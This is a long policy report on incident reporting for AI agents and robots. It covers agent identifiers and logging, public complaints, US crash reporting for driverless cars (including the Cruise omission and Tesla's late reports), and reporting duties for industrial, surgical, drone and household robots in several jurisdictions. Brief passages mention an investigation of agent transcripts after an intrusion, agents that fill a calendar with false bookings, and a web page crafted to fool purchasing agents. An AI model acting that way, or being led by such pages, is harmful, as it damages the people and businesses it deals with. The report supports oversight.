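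The objection is much weaker against an identifier that reveals only that an agent is present and who operates it, which is about as much as a delivery driver's uniform discloses. It is stronger against an identifier that follows a person. A code for each user can be fairly harmless if every website receives a different one, but if websites all receive the same code, they can combine their records and reconstruct what the person did across the web.

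Central logs are the hardest to justify. A government database of everything agents do would attract thieves and tempt officials to misuse it, and most of it would concern people who had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues favour giving each party the least access it needs. A regulator might routinely receive only totals. Investigators could get records without names, and someone independent could decide whether they need to identify a user. For most agents, this suggests that operators should keep the logs and open them to others only when an incident justifies it.

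One weakness of that arrangement is that the operator may be the company under investigation. METR initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report. METR praised OpenAI for co-operating, but a less willing company could have refused to supply more than the first 285. A regulator would need the power to demand complete records, and operators would need a duty to preserve them. Otherwise, access after an incident would be limited to what the company chose to share.

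The other weakness is that somebody has to notice the incident first. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and hires job applicants, and whose bias might become apparent only when someone compares many decisions over a long period. No single decision would justify opening the logs. Regularly reporting statistics, such as the number of applicants an agent rejected in each group, could fill part of this gap without exposing individuals.

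Identifiers could also give certified operators too much power. If banks and shops accept only agents from these operators, people may have to use them even when their products log too much or work badly in the user's language. Cloudflare already requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for keeping identifiers open to everyone. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for riskier tools, or for businesses before private individuals. Both limits seem sensible. An agent that transfers money or orders dangerous chemicals should have to identify itself, but there is little reason to require this of one that only reads the news.

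### What victims and the public can add

Victims can report harm that no one would have noticed from logs. When agents run locally, victims may be the only people who both know that something happened and want to report it. They are also well placed to notice harm from many agents at once, because the combined effects show up on their website or in their bank account. If 30 dental practices reported in the same week that their calendars were full but their waiting rooms were empty, a regulator would have a lead that no operator could have supplied.

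Public reports also provide a check on companies' own accounts, as independent researchers did in the RubyGems case.

Such reports are much less useful for attribution. The dental practice may suspect an agent, but a malicious human or an old-fashioned booking script could have left the same traces. A form for the public should therefore accept suspicions, but ask people to attach whatever their systems recorded, such as the times, network addresses and signatures of the requests. Most receptionists won't know where to find these, so booking software companies could add a button that collects them.

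Identifiers and public reports are more useful together. A signature on a booking request is of little use until someone complains about the booking, and a complaint is hard to pursue unless something links it to an operator. If the requests were signed, a regulator could group complaints about the same operator and ask that operator to check its logs for those times. Without signatures, the regulator could still group complaints by what happened, but it might never find out who was responsible.

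Regulators would also receive mistaken and malicious reports, including some from competitors. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, and tools that make reporting easier. Ease is especially important here because the dental practice gains almost nothing by filing a report, and its receptionist will probably have cancelled the 40 bookings by Monday lunchtime.

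## What has crash reporting for driverless cars shown?

A driverless car is much easier to identify than the agent that filled the dentist's calendar. It has a number plate and a known manufacturer, and a crash usually leaves damage that someone can photograph. Regulators have collected reports about these cars for longer than about any other embodied AI. California has required crash reports since 2014 from companies testing self-driving cars, and the US government has required them since 2021, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The federal reports have helped to find faults in particular vehicles, but for most companies they can't show how often the cars crash.

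### Who must report, and how quickly

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it. There were 106 of them in May 2026.

The order covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road. The deadline depends on what the crash did:

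| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage of more than $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle crashed alone or hit something | 15th of the next month | No report |

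A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report just because its software handed control to a human at the last moment, as in the example of the humanoid and the hot oil.

The deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so an unverified newspaper article, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

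Most of a report becomes public, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative of what happened. These are probably the fields an outside engineer would most like to read.

A Waymo report from October 2026 shows how much a narrative can add. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces it with the exact date and street names removed. A pickup truck was towing a trailer the wrong way along a one-way street in Atlanta. The Waymo stopped to let it pass, but the truck turned and the trailer scraped the side of the stationary car. A passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. Without the narrative, a reader would know that a Waymo and a pickup truck had collided and someone had gone to hospital,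 but would struggle to work out why.

### What changed in 2025

Before the amendment, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight. If they had nothing to report in a given month, they had to confirm that.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the deadline for reporting a crash moved from one day to five. The old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, yet NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash, so the extra four days seem a small loss. The change to the rule on updates matters more, because a company now has to update a report only when it receives materially new information about certain fields, and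 it has no duty to look for that information.

The order remains in force in this form and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), reports that the agency considered 14 comments on the order. Most supported it but proposed changes, and the agency kept it as it was. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is developing separate requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

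### What the totals can and can't show

Christopher Wiacek, an analyst at NHTSA, removed duplicate reports and counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on within the previous 30 seconds (*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, 2026). All but 56 involved light vehicles such as cars. Light-vehicle crashes rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025.

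Rear-end crashes were the most common type, at 31%, and in 97% of them the other vehicle ran into the automated one. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. Human drivers may well have caused most of these crashes, but a car can also get hit from behind because it stopped abruptly for no good reason. NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary.

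The 2025 amendment removed many minor crashes of this kind from the data. If another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

NHTSA warns readers not to rank companies by their number of crash reports. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives as one reason that companies differ in how much they know about crashes. A robotaxi sends data to its operator almost immediately. The maker of a private car with Level 2 assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company with better sensors and data connections can therefore report more crashes and look more dangerous.

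The other main reason is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA first released the data in 2022, it concluded that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers' safety, and this is still true for nearly all manufacturers. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and did not design it for comparing crash rates.

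The order seems to work as an early warning. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after finding 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that a recall of 223 vehicles followed in August, to correct software that could let the cars merge without leaving a safe distance.

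NHTSA could see that pattern from 16 descriptions of similar mistakes, without knowing Avride's mileage. Avride replied that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to distance driven, but the federal data can't be used to check this.

### Why counts need exposure data

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Readers told only about the number of crashes would get the opposite impression from readers told only about the rate, though both reports would be true.

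Crash counts from different cities can mislead unless they are adjusted for miles driven. Waymo's published figures imply about 52 crashes with injuries in Phoenix and about seven in Atlanta. But its cars had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix and fewer than nine million in Atlanta, so the rate was lower in Phoenix, at 0.56 per million miles compared with 0.81 in Atlanta. Seven crashes are also too few to give a reliable rate for Atlanta.

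It is even harder to interpret a record with no crashes at all. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). To find a 95% upper bound, one looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

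In 2023, the United States had 37,654 fatal crashes over about 3.25 trillion miles, or about 1.16 per 100 million miles. Even if a company's cars are excellent, ten million miles without a fatal crash is only enough to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 26 times the national rate. To show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than the national one, the company would need about 260 million miles without a fatal crash.

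Waymo has passed that distance, but one of its cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the national figure also includes vehicles that weren't at fault. With one fatal crash, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, which for Waymo's 271 million miles is 1.75 per 100 million. Further fatal crashes would raise it again. The best estimate of Waymo's rate could still be far below the national rate, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to establish whether its death rate is lower.

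Waymo's software changes over time, and a new version may be better or worse than the one that drove most of the miles, so a clean record is weak evidence about recently introduced faults. The assumption of independence can also fail, because one bad update could affect every car in the fleet on the same day.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a robotaxi company's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile makes the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are. The fatal-crash calculation above counts crashes, not vehicles, so it somewhat overstates the mileage a company would need.

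### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. It also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

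The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road and leaves out freeways. Because busy districts tend to have more crashes, Waymo's researchers also give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been a poor comparison.

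NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. The correction is uncertain because the unreported share may differ between cities. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no such correction, and they still favour Waymo by a wide margin.

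Waymo's researchers did the analysis using Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. They have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases enough data for others to repeat the calculation, but repeating it doesn't test whether the data are complete. Even without the correction, Waymo would have to have left out almost three quarters of its injury crashes for its advantage in such crashes to disappear. That seems very unlikely, because passengers, police officers and other drivers can also report crashes.

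Outside researchers have reached a similar result. IIHS studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, a period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

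IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". It also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. They discarded hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the remaining incidents because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report.

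Waymo's cars are therefore very probably safer than the average driver on city streets in the places studied. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the advantage over a sober and attentive driver would be smaller. That comparison is hard to make because nobody has good figures for how far such drivers travel. The results don't show how the cars perform in snow, which these cities rarely get, or how safe any other company's cars are.

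The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if someone alleges that it contributed. This is fair, since police data don't count such vehicles either, but it means that an accident like the cyclist's with the grocery robot would be left out.

IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location from every company, and to stop companies from withholding entire narratives. It also wants reports to distinguish between remote workers who steer the car and those who only advise it. NHTSA has not adopted these changes. In a general reply to commenters, it said that many of their proposals would increase the burden on companies or need a costly overhaul. That is a weak argument against requiring robotaxi operators to report mileage, since they already collect it. The argument is stronger for makers of private cars, because those cars' data connections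 vary.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged to General Motors, was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

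Cruise met officials the next day and filed the one-day report that NHTSA then required. That report described the collision but omitted the dragging, as did the ten-day update. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials.

In several meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and didn't point out the dragging after the first stop. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the full video and received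 it on 13 October.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines came later and were fairly small:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

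Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in fines. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The regulators needed the original video and someone to watch it to the end, and it helped that more than one agency was asking questions. A faster deadline would not have helped, because Cruise's first report was on time. The case is a strong argument for giving investigators the recording as well as the company's description, at least when someone has been badly hurt. The car's behaviour after the impact belongs in the report's narrative, a field that companies can still ask NHTSA to keep from the public.

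### Late reports from Tesla

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many of its crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA investigated the cause and extent of the delays, and whether any reports were still missing or incomplete.

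If Tesla's explanation is right, the reporting system failed without anyone hiding anything. Tesla's cars can send crash data automatically, so a fault in the software that sorts those data can delay many reports at once. A regulator would find this hard to notice, because a company with a broken reporting system looks much like one whose cars have stopped crashing. Mileage data would help here too, since a sudden drop in reported crashes per mile would at least give the regulator a reason to check for missing reports.

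Redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn about crashes involving Tesla's driving systems. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which one of these systems was listed as engaged. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, or that someone tried to turn it on, in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without the crash narrative, readers can't tell whether the system steered into something or a driver overrode it.

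### Monitoring under UN and UK rules

The American order mainly collects reports of individual crashes. The UN and British approaches put more weight on monitoring a system throughout its life.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorways and similar roads but may prompt a person to take over. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or makes an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can therefore establish whether the person or the system was driving. Manufacturers must also monitor safety incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system.

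Broader UN rules would cover automated driving systems in general. A manufacturer would need a safety management system and a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles are safe. It would then monitor them in service, report serious events quickly and send regular reports on overall performance. The UN guidance underlying the rules lists several reportable events that need not involve a crash, such as driving outside the intended conditions or failing to come to a safe stop. Under the guidance, manufacturers would also report totals relative to hours or distance driven, which the American order does not require.

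A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. If adopted then, the regulation could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, so manufacturers were not yet reporting under it in late 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and requires the government to monitor the vehicles' general performance and publish annual reports. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find safety lessons, without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. In the United States, prosecutors had to use a general law on false records against Cruise.

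| Framework | What the authority receives | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Reports of individual crashes, without mileage | In force until April 2028 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Reports of critical incidents. The car also keeps a record of who was driving. | In force |
| Broader UN rules | Serious events, and regular reports relative to use | Not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Information that the government requires through regulations and notices | Main duties planned for the second half of 2027 |

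The American order has produced more than five years of public data. The UN and British designs seem better, particularly for exposure data and for events without a crash, but it is not yet clear whether manufacturers' periodic reports under them will contain anything useful or whether the public will see them.

### Dangerous events without a crash

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. According to Fortune, the company said there were no injuries or collisions.

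None of these events would have required a report under NHTSA's order, which defines a crash as a physical impact that results or allegedly results in damage, injury or death. Waymo's 82% figure would not include them either, because no one was injured and because the comparison covers only surface streets. A state regulator still treated the events as serious, which was reasonable because construction workers stand on closed freeways and don't expect traffic.

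In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for three minutes may contribute to a death without touching anybody, and the incident would not appear in the crash data.

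That spring, NHTSA considered requiring reports of near misses and of cases where the automation successfully avoided a collision, but decided against it because of the extra work for companies. It can still learn about such events from complaints and the media, and it can investigate them. The decision makes sense for ordinary near misses, since a car in a city may brake sharply for a pedestrian many times a day, but less sense for a short list of rare events that a company can easily recognise, such as entering a closed road, ignoring a police officer's directions or blocking an emergency vehicle.

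Someone outside the company can also start a report. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the state. The state can therefore learn about violations the company didn't notice, but only when a police officer saw them.

### What carries over to robots and software agents

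The most useful part of the American order is its simple trigger. An employee can tell within hours whether an airbag went off or somebody went to hospital, without deciding whether the AI was at fault. A rule for agents could use similar triggers, such as an unauthorised payment or the deletion of a live database. It could also adapt the 30-second window by requiring a company to report an incident if an agent had been acting on the account shortly before the damage, even if a person took the final step.

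NHTSA estimates that each of these short reports takes about two hours to prepare, and that together they cost companies about $2.4 million a year in staff time. Most take the agency's analysts about 15 minutes to review. This low burden supports asking for a brief report first and saving full investigations for serious cases.

Miles are a poor measure of exposure for a humanoid that barely moves while it lifts someone out of bed, so its operator would have to count the hours it spends near people instead. Robots also lack a human benchmark as good as the one for cars. Police have recorded road crashes for decades and governments estimate how far people drive, but there is no comparable record of how often people drop plates or bump into patients.

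For software agents, the obvious unit is the number of tasks, and the 3/*n* rule applies in principle. If an agent completes 30,000 purchases without an unauthorised payment, the upper bound on the rate of such payments is one in 10,000. But that holds only if future purchases resemble past ones. Road users don't usually try to exploit a car's weaknesses, whereas a criminal who finds a web page that fools one purchasing agent can try it on every copy the same day.

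The American order also depends on the regulator being able to list the companies responsible. NHTSA can do this for cars because few firms can build them and the vehicles need registration, but it could not list everyone who assembles an agent at home from open-weight models. A regulator also cannot rely on incidents involving agents being as visible as car crashes. Cruise's omission came to light partly because the incident left a woman badly injured on a public street, in front of a camera. An agent that copies the wrong client's files may leave only a log, and the company that has to report the incident may be the only one that can read it.

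## How are accidents with other robots reported?

No other kind of robot has its own reporting order like the American one for driverless cars. Accidents with factory arms, surgical robots, household robots and drones come under older laws on workplaces, medical devices, consumer products and aviation. Which law applies depends mainly on where the robot was working and who got hurt.

| Setting | United States | European Union |
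|---|---|---|
| Factories and warehouses | Employers report deaths within 8 hours, and amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions within 24 hours | Employers report accidents to national authorities, under national rules |
| Hospitals | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals have narrower duties. | Manufacturers report serious incidents to national authorities |
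| Homes | Companies report dangerous defects within 24 hours | Manufacturers report accidents that cause death or serious injury |
| Small drones | Pilots report serious injuries, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, within 10 days | Operators report deaths, serious injuries and incidents involving crewed aircraft within 72 hours |

These duties apply whether or not AI played a part. That keeps them simple, but readers of a report may learn nothing about AI's role unless the person writing it happens to mention it.

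### Factories and warehouses

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, publishes the severe injury reports it receives from employers. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, these reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories, because the others enforce their own rules. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot in California, the accident won't appear in the data.

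EU law requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave someone unfit for work for more than three working days. National laws determine what employers must report and on which form, so adding a question about AI would mean changing many forms.

Researchers who want to count robot accidents usually have to search the written descriptions in accident reports. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues concluded that the reports need more structured and detailed descriptions.

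Their count averages about ten accidents a year. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in one state, or about 54 a year. Much of the difference is probably because OSHA's severe injury reports leave out most injuries that require only medical care or no more than a week off work, which made up 85% of the Ohio claims.

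To find the Ohio cases, the researchers searched for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", along with misspellings such as "robto". This produced 2,399 claims, each with a description of one to three sentences, and three people read every one. In 55% of the confirmed cases, they couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they couldn't tell whether its power was on. They recorded whether people worked closely with the robot, but had no category for whether AI controlled it.

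"Robot-related" is also a broad label. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, which could include a back injury from loading parts into a machine. Better software would not have prevented many of these injuries.

Deaths are easier to find because US officials compile each record from several sources, such as death certificates and news reports. Even so, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) had to use keywords to identify 41 robot-related deaths, because the official injury codes had no separate category for robots and grouped surgical robots with other medical equipment. In 32 of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance, so robot accident reports should state whether someone was repairing or cleaning the machine.

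Investigators in Washington State also search for keywords. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, argues that a standard classification of robot injuries would help.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles US injury figures, added a code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure", starting with data for 2023. It belongs to a group of codes for safety equipment and controls that failed to protect someone. The code's title could cover both a vision system that misjudged a distance and a motor that wore out, but it might not cover a robot that hit someone while working as designed.

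OSHA has also begun to apply this classification to the descriptions in employers' injury records, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Researchers may therefore soon be able to find some robot accidents by their codes, without having to search the descriptions for "robot" and its misspellings.

### Hospitals

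Medical device manufacturers must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The AI incident laws mostly don't require reports of such near misses. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which also includes reports from doctors and patients.

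For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to find and sort the database's reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports. Manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of them.

| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

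Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there was roughly one report for every 160 operations. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. They were more common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, and reported deaths per operation were about nine times as high. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest this was because those operations were more complex and the surgeons had less experience with robots.

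The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed before 2013 and found that half listed the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause. Another 7% listed mistakes by staff, and 31% gave no cause.

The malfunction figures are less reliable. Studies from individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, more than six times the rate in the FDA's data. The number of reports can also rise without any change in safety. In 2013, there were about 32 times as many reports as in 2006, but only ten times as many operations. The main manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and media coverage probably made people more likely to report problems.

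Most of these robots were instruments that a surgeon controlled from a console, so the study is only indirect evidence about reporting on AI. But it shows how hard it is to separate mechanical faults from software faults. In 1,078 reports, an instrument operated in an unintended way, for example by moving without the surgeon's command. A software error could cause this, but so could a damaged cable or a foot on the wrong pedal. Another 536 reports mentioned "system errors", which means the robot's own safety checks had detected a problem, but the error message doesn't necessarily show where the problem began.

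Many accidents had several causes. In one operation, an electronic component failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgical team had too little training for this, and the surgeon decided to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation took a very long time and injured the patient. A form with one box for "cause" would have forced whoever filled it in to choose between the component failure, the lack of training and the surgeon's decision.

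The data in this study are at least 13 years old, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes them as the most comprehensive available. More recent studies tend to cover a single type of operation. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports on hip replacement robots between 2017 and 2021. To find them, they had to combine search terms with a general product class, "orthopaedic stereotaxic equipment".

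In the EU, manufacturers report serious incidents with medical devices under medical device law. The AI Act also applies to high-risk AI in these devices, an overlap that the industry group DIGITALEUROPE criticised in *AI omnibus* (2026). But Article 73 of the Act requires a separate AI report on a medical device incident only if it breached fundamental rights. If a surgical robot's AI caused it to cut an artery, the manufacturer would file an ordinary device report, and an authority that handles only AI might not hear about it.

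### Drones

The threshold for reporting a drone accident is low in the United States, where $600 of damage to a parked car is enough to require a report. But a near miss, such as a drone passing a few centimetres from a pedestrian's head, does not have to be reported there or, for most small drones, in the EU. Aviation authorities do accept voluntary reports.

The pilot or operator has to report a drone accident, which makes sense when a person is flying. If the drone chose its own route, the operator may know only that it suddenly turned left, while the manufacturer has the data that could explain why. The reporting duty is the same whether the person or the drone was in control, so an analyst would have to look for that information in the description of the accident.

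### Homes

People can now buy humanoid robots for their homes. China's Unitree sells one for $4,900, and the American company Figure AI began testing its third-generation humanoid in real homes in late 2025 (Ingold, 2026, *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*). The injury studies above include no accidents after 2022, so they can't show how often robots like these hurt people.

In the United States, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Consumers can also report accidents on a public website.

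Ingold argues that it is unclear which US agency should receive reports about embodied AI. This overstates the uncertainty for burns and broken bones, because the CPSC already has authority over consumer products. The argument is more convincing for the other events that Ingold wants companies to report, such as near misses, privacy violations and unexpected autonomous behaviour. Ingold also notes that the CPSC's rules assume products stay much the same after they leave the factory, and that the agency has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots.

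The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, has a simpler trigger. If a product causes a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must use an online portal to notify the authorities in the country where it happened. The manufacturer doesn't first have to conclude that the product was defective. The duty also covers consumer products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

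### The EU's rules for AI in machinery

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to inform national authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply with the regulation and presents a risk. This duty covers dangerous products, and an accident doesn't always prove that a product was dangerous. Article 73 of the AI Act would have added a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI in machines.

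Since the 2026 amendment, Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, a year after the original date for high-risk AI in products. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the Commission's text.

The new machinery rules could therefore apply for up to 18 months without any specific duty to report accidents involving AI. It is also uncertain what reporting duty would apply after that. The European Union's amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but does not state that the 15-day limit will carry over. It also directs the Commission to put the new requirements in an annex about how manufacturers must design and build machines, which is an awkward place for a duty to contact an authority after an accident.

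The duty will also cover only some robots. Freshfields explains that AI in a product counts as high-risk under these rules only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and if an outside body is required to assess it. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, so an accident with one of those might not require an AI incident report.

A model that controls a robot's grip has no "safety function", like the model that moves the factory arm. But the new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", so a grip model in a robot that carries boiling water could well qualify. Companies will have grounds to argue that it doesn't, because the amendment's preamble describes the change as a way to keep the high-risk category from growing too wide.

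A humanoid that counts as a household appliance falls outside the Machinery Regulation and will probably come under the EU's law on radio equipment. The AI Act still applies more fully to products under that law than to machinery, so its Article 73 could apply directly to a humanoid sold for housework. A nearly identical one sold to a laundry would come under the machinery rules.

The amendment reduces duplicate work. EUROGIP expects that machinery manufacturers will, in principle, no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, and DIGITALEUROPE estimates that this will save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. But that saving comes from removing assessments before sale, so it is not an argument against requiring a short report when a machine injures someone.

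### China, Japan and South Korea

Freshfields' July 2026 overview mentions no accident-reporting duty specifically for humanoids in China or South Korea. China adopted a national framework of standards for embodied AI in February 2026 but did not publish it. A committee is working on standards for safety, ethics and data security. The city of Hangzhou, where many robotics companies operate, is developing its own tiers for embodied AI products.

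South Korea's general AI law sets stricter rules for "high-impact" systems, which will probably include robots in health care and critical infrastructure. These rules require human oversight and continuing risk assessment. Foreign companies that provide such systems must appoint a representative in the country, so the authorities should at least have someone to contact after an accident.

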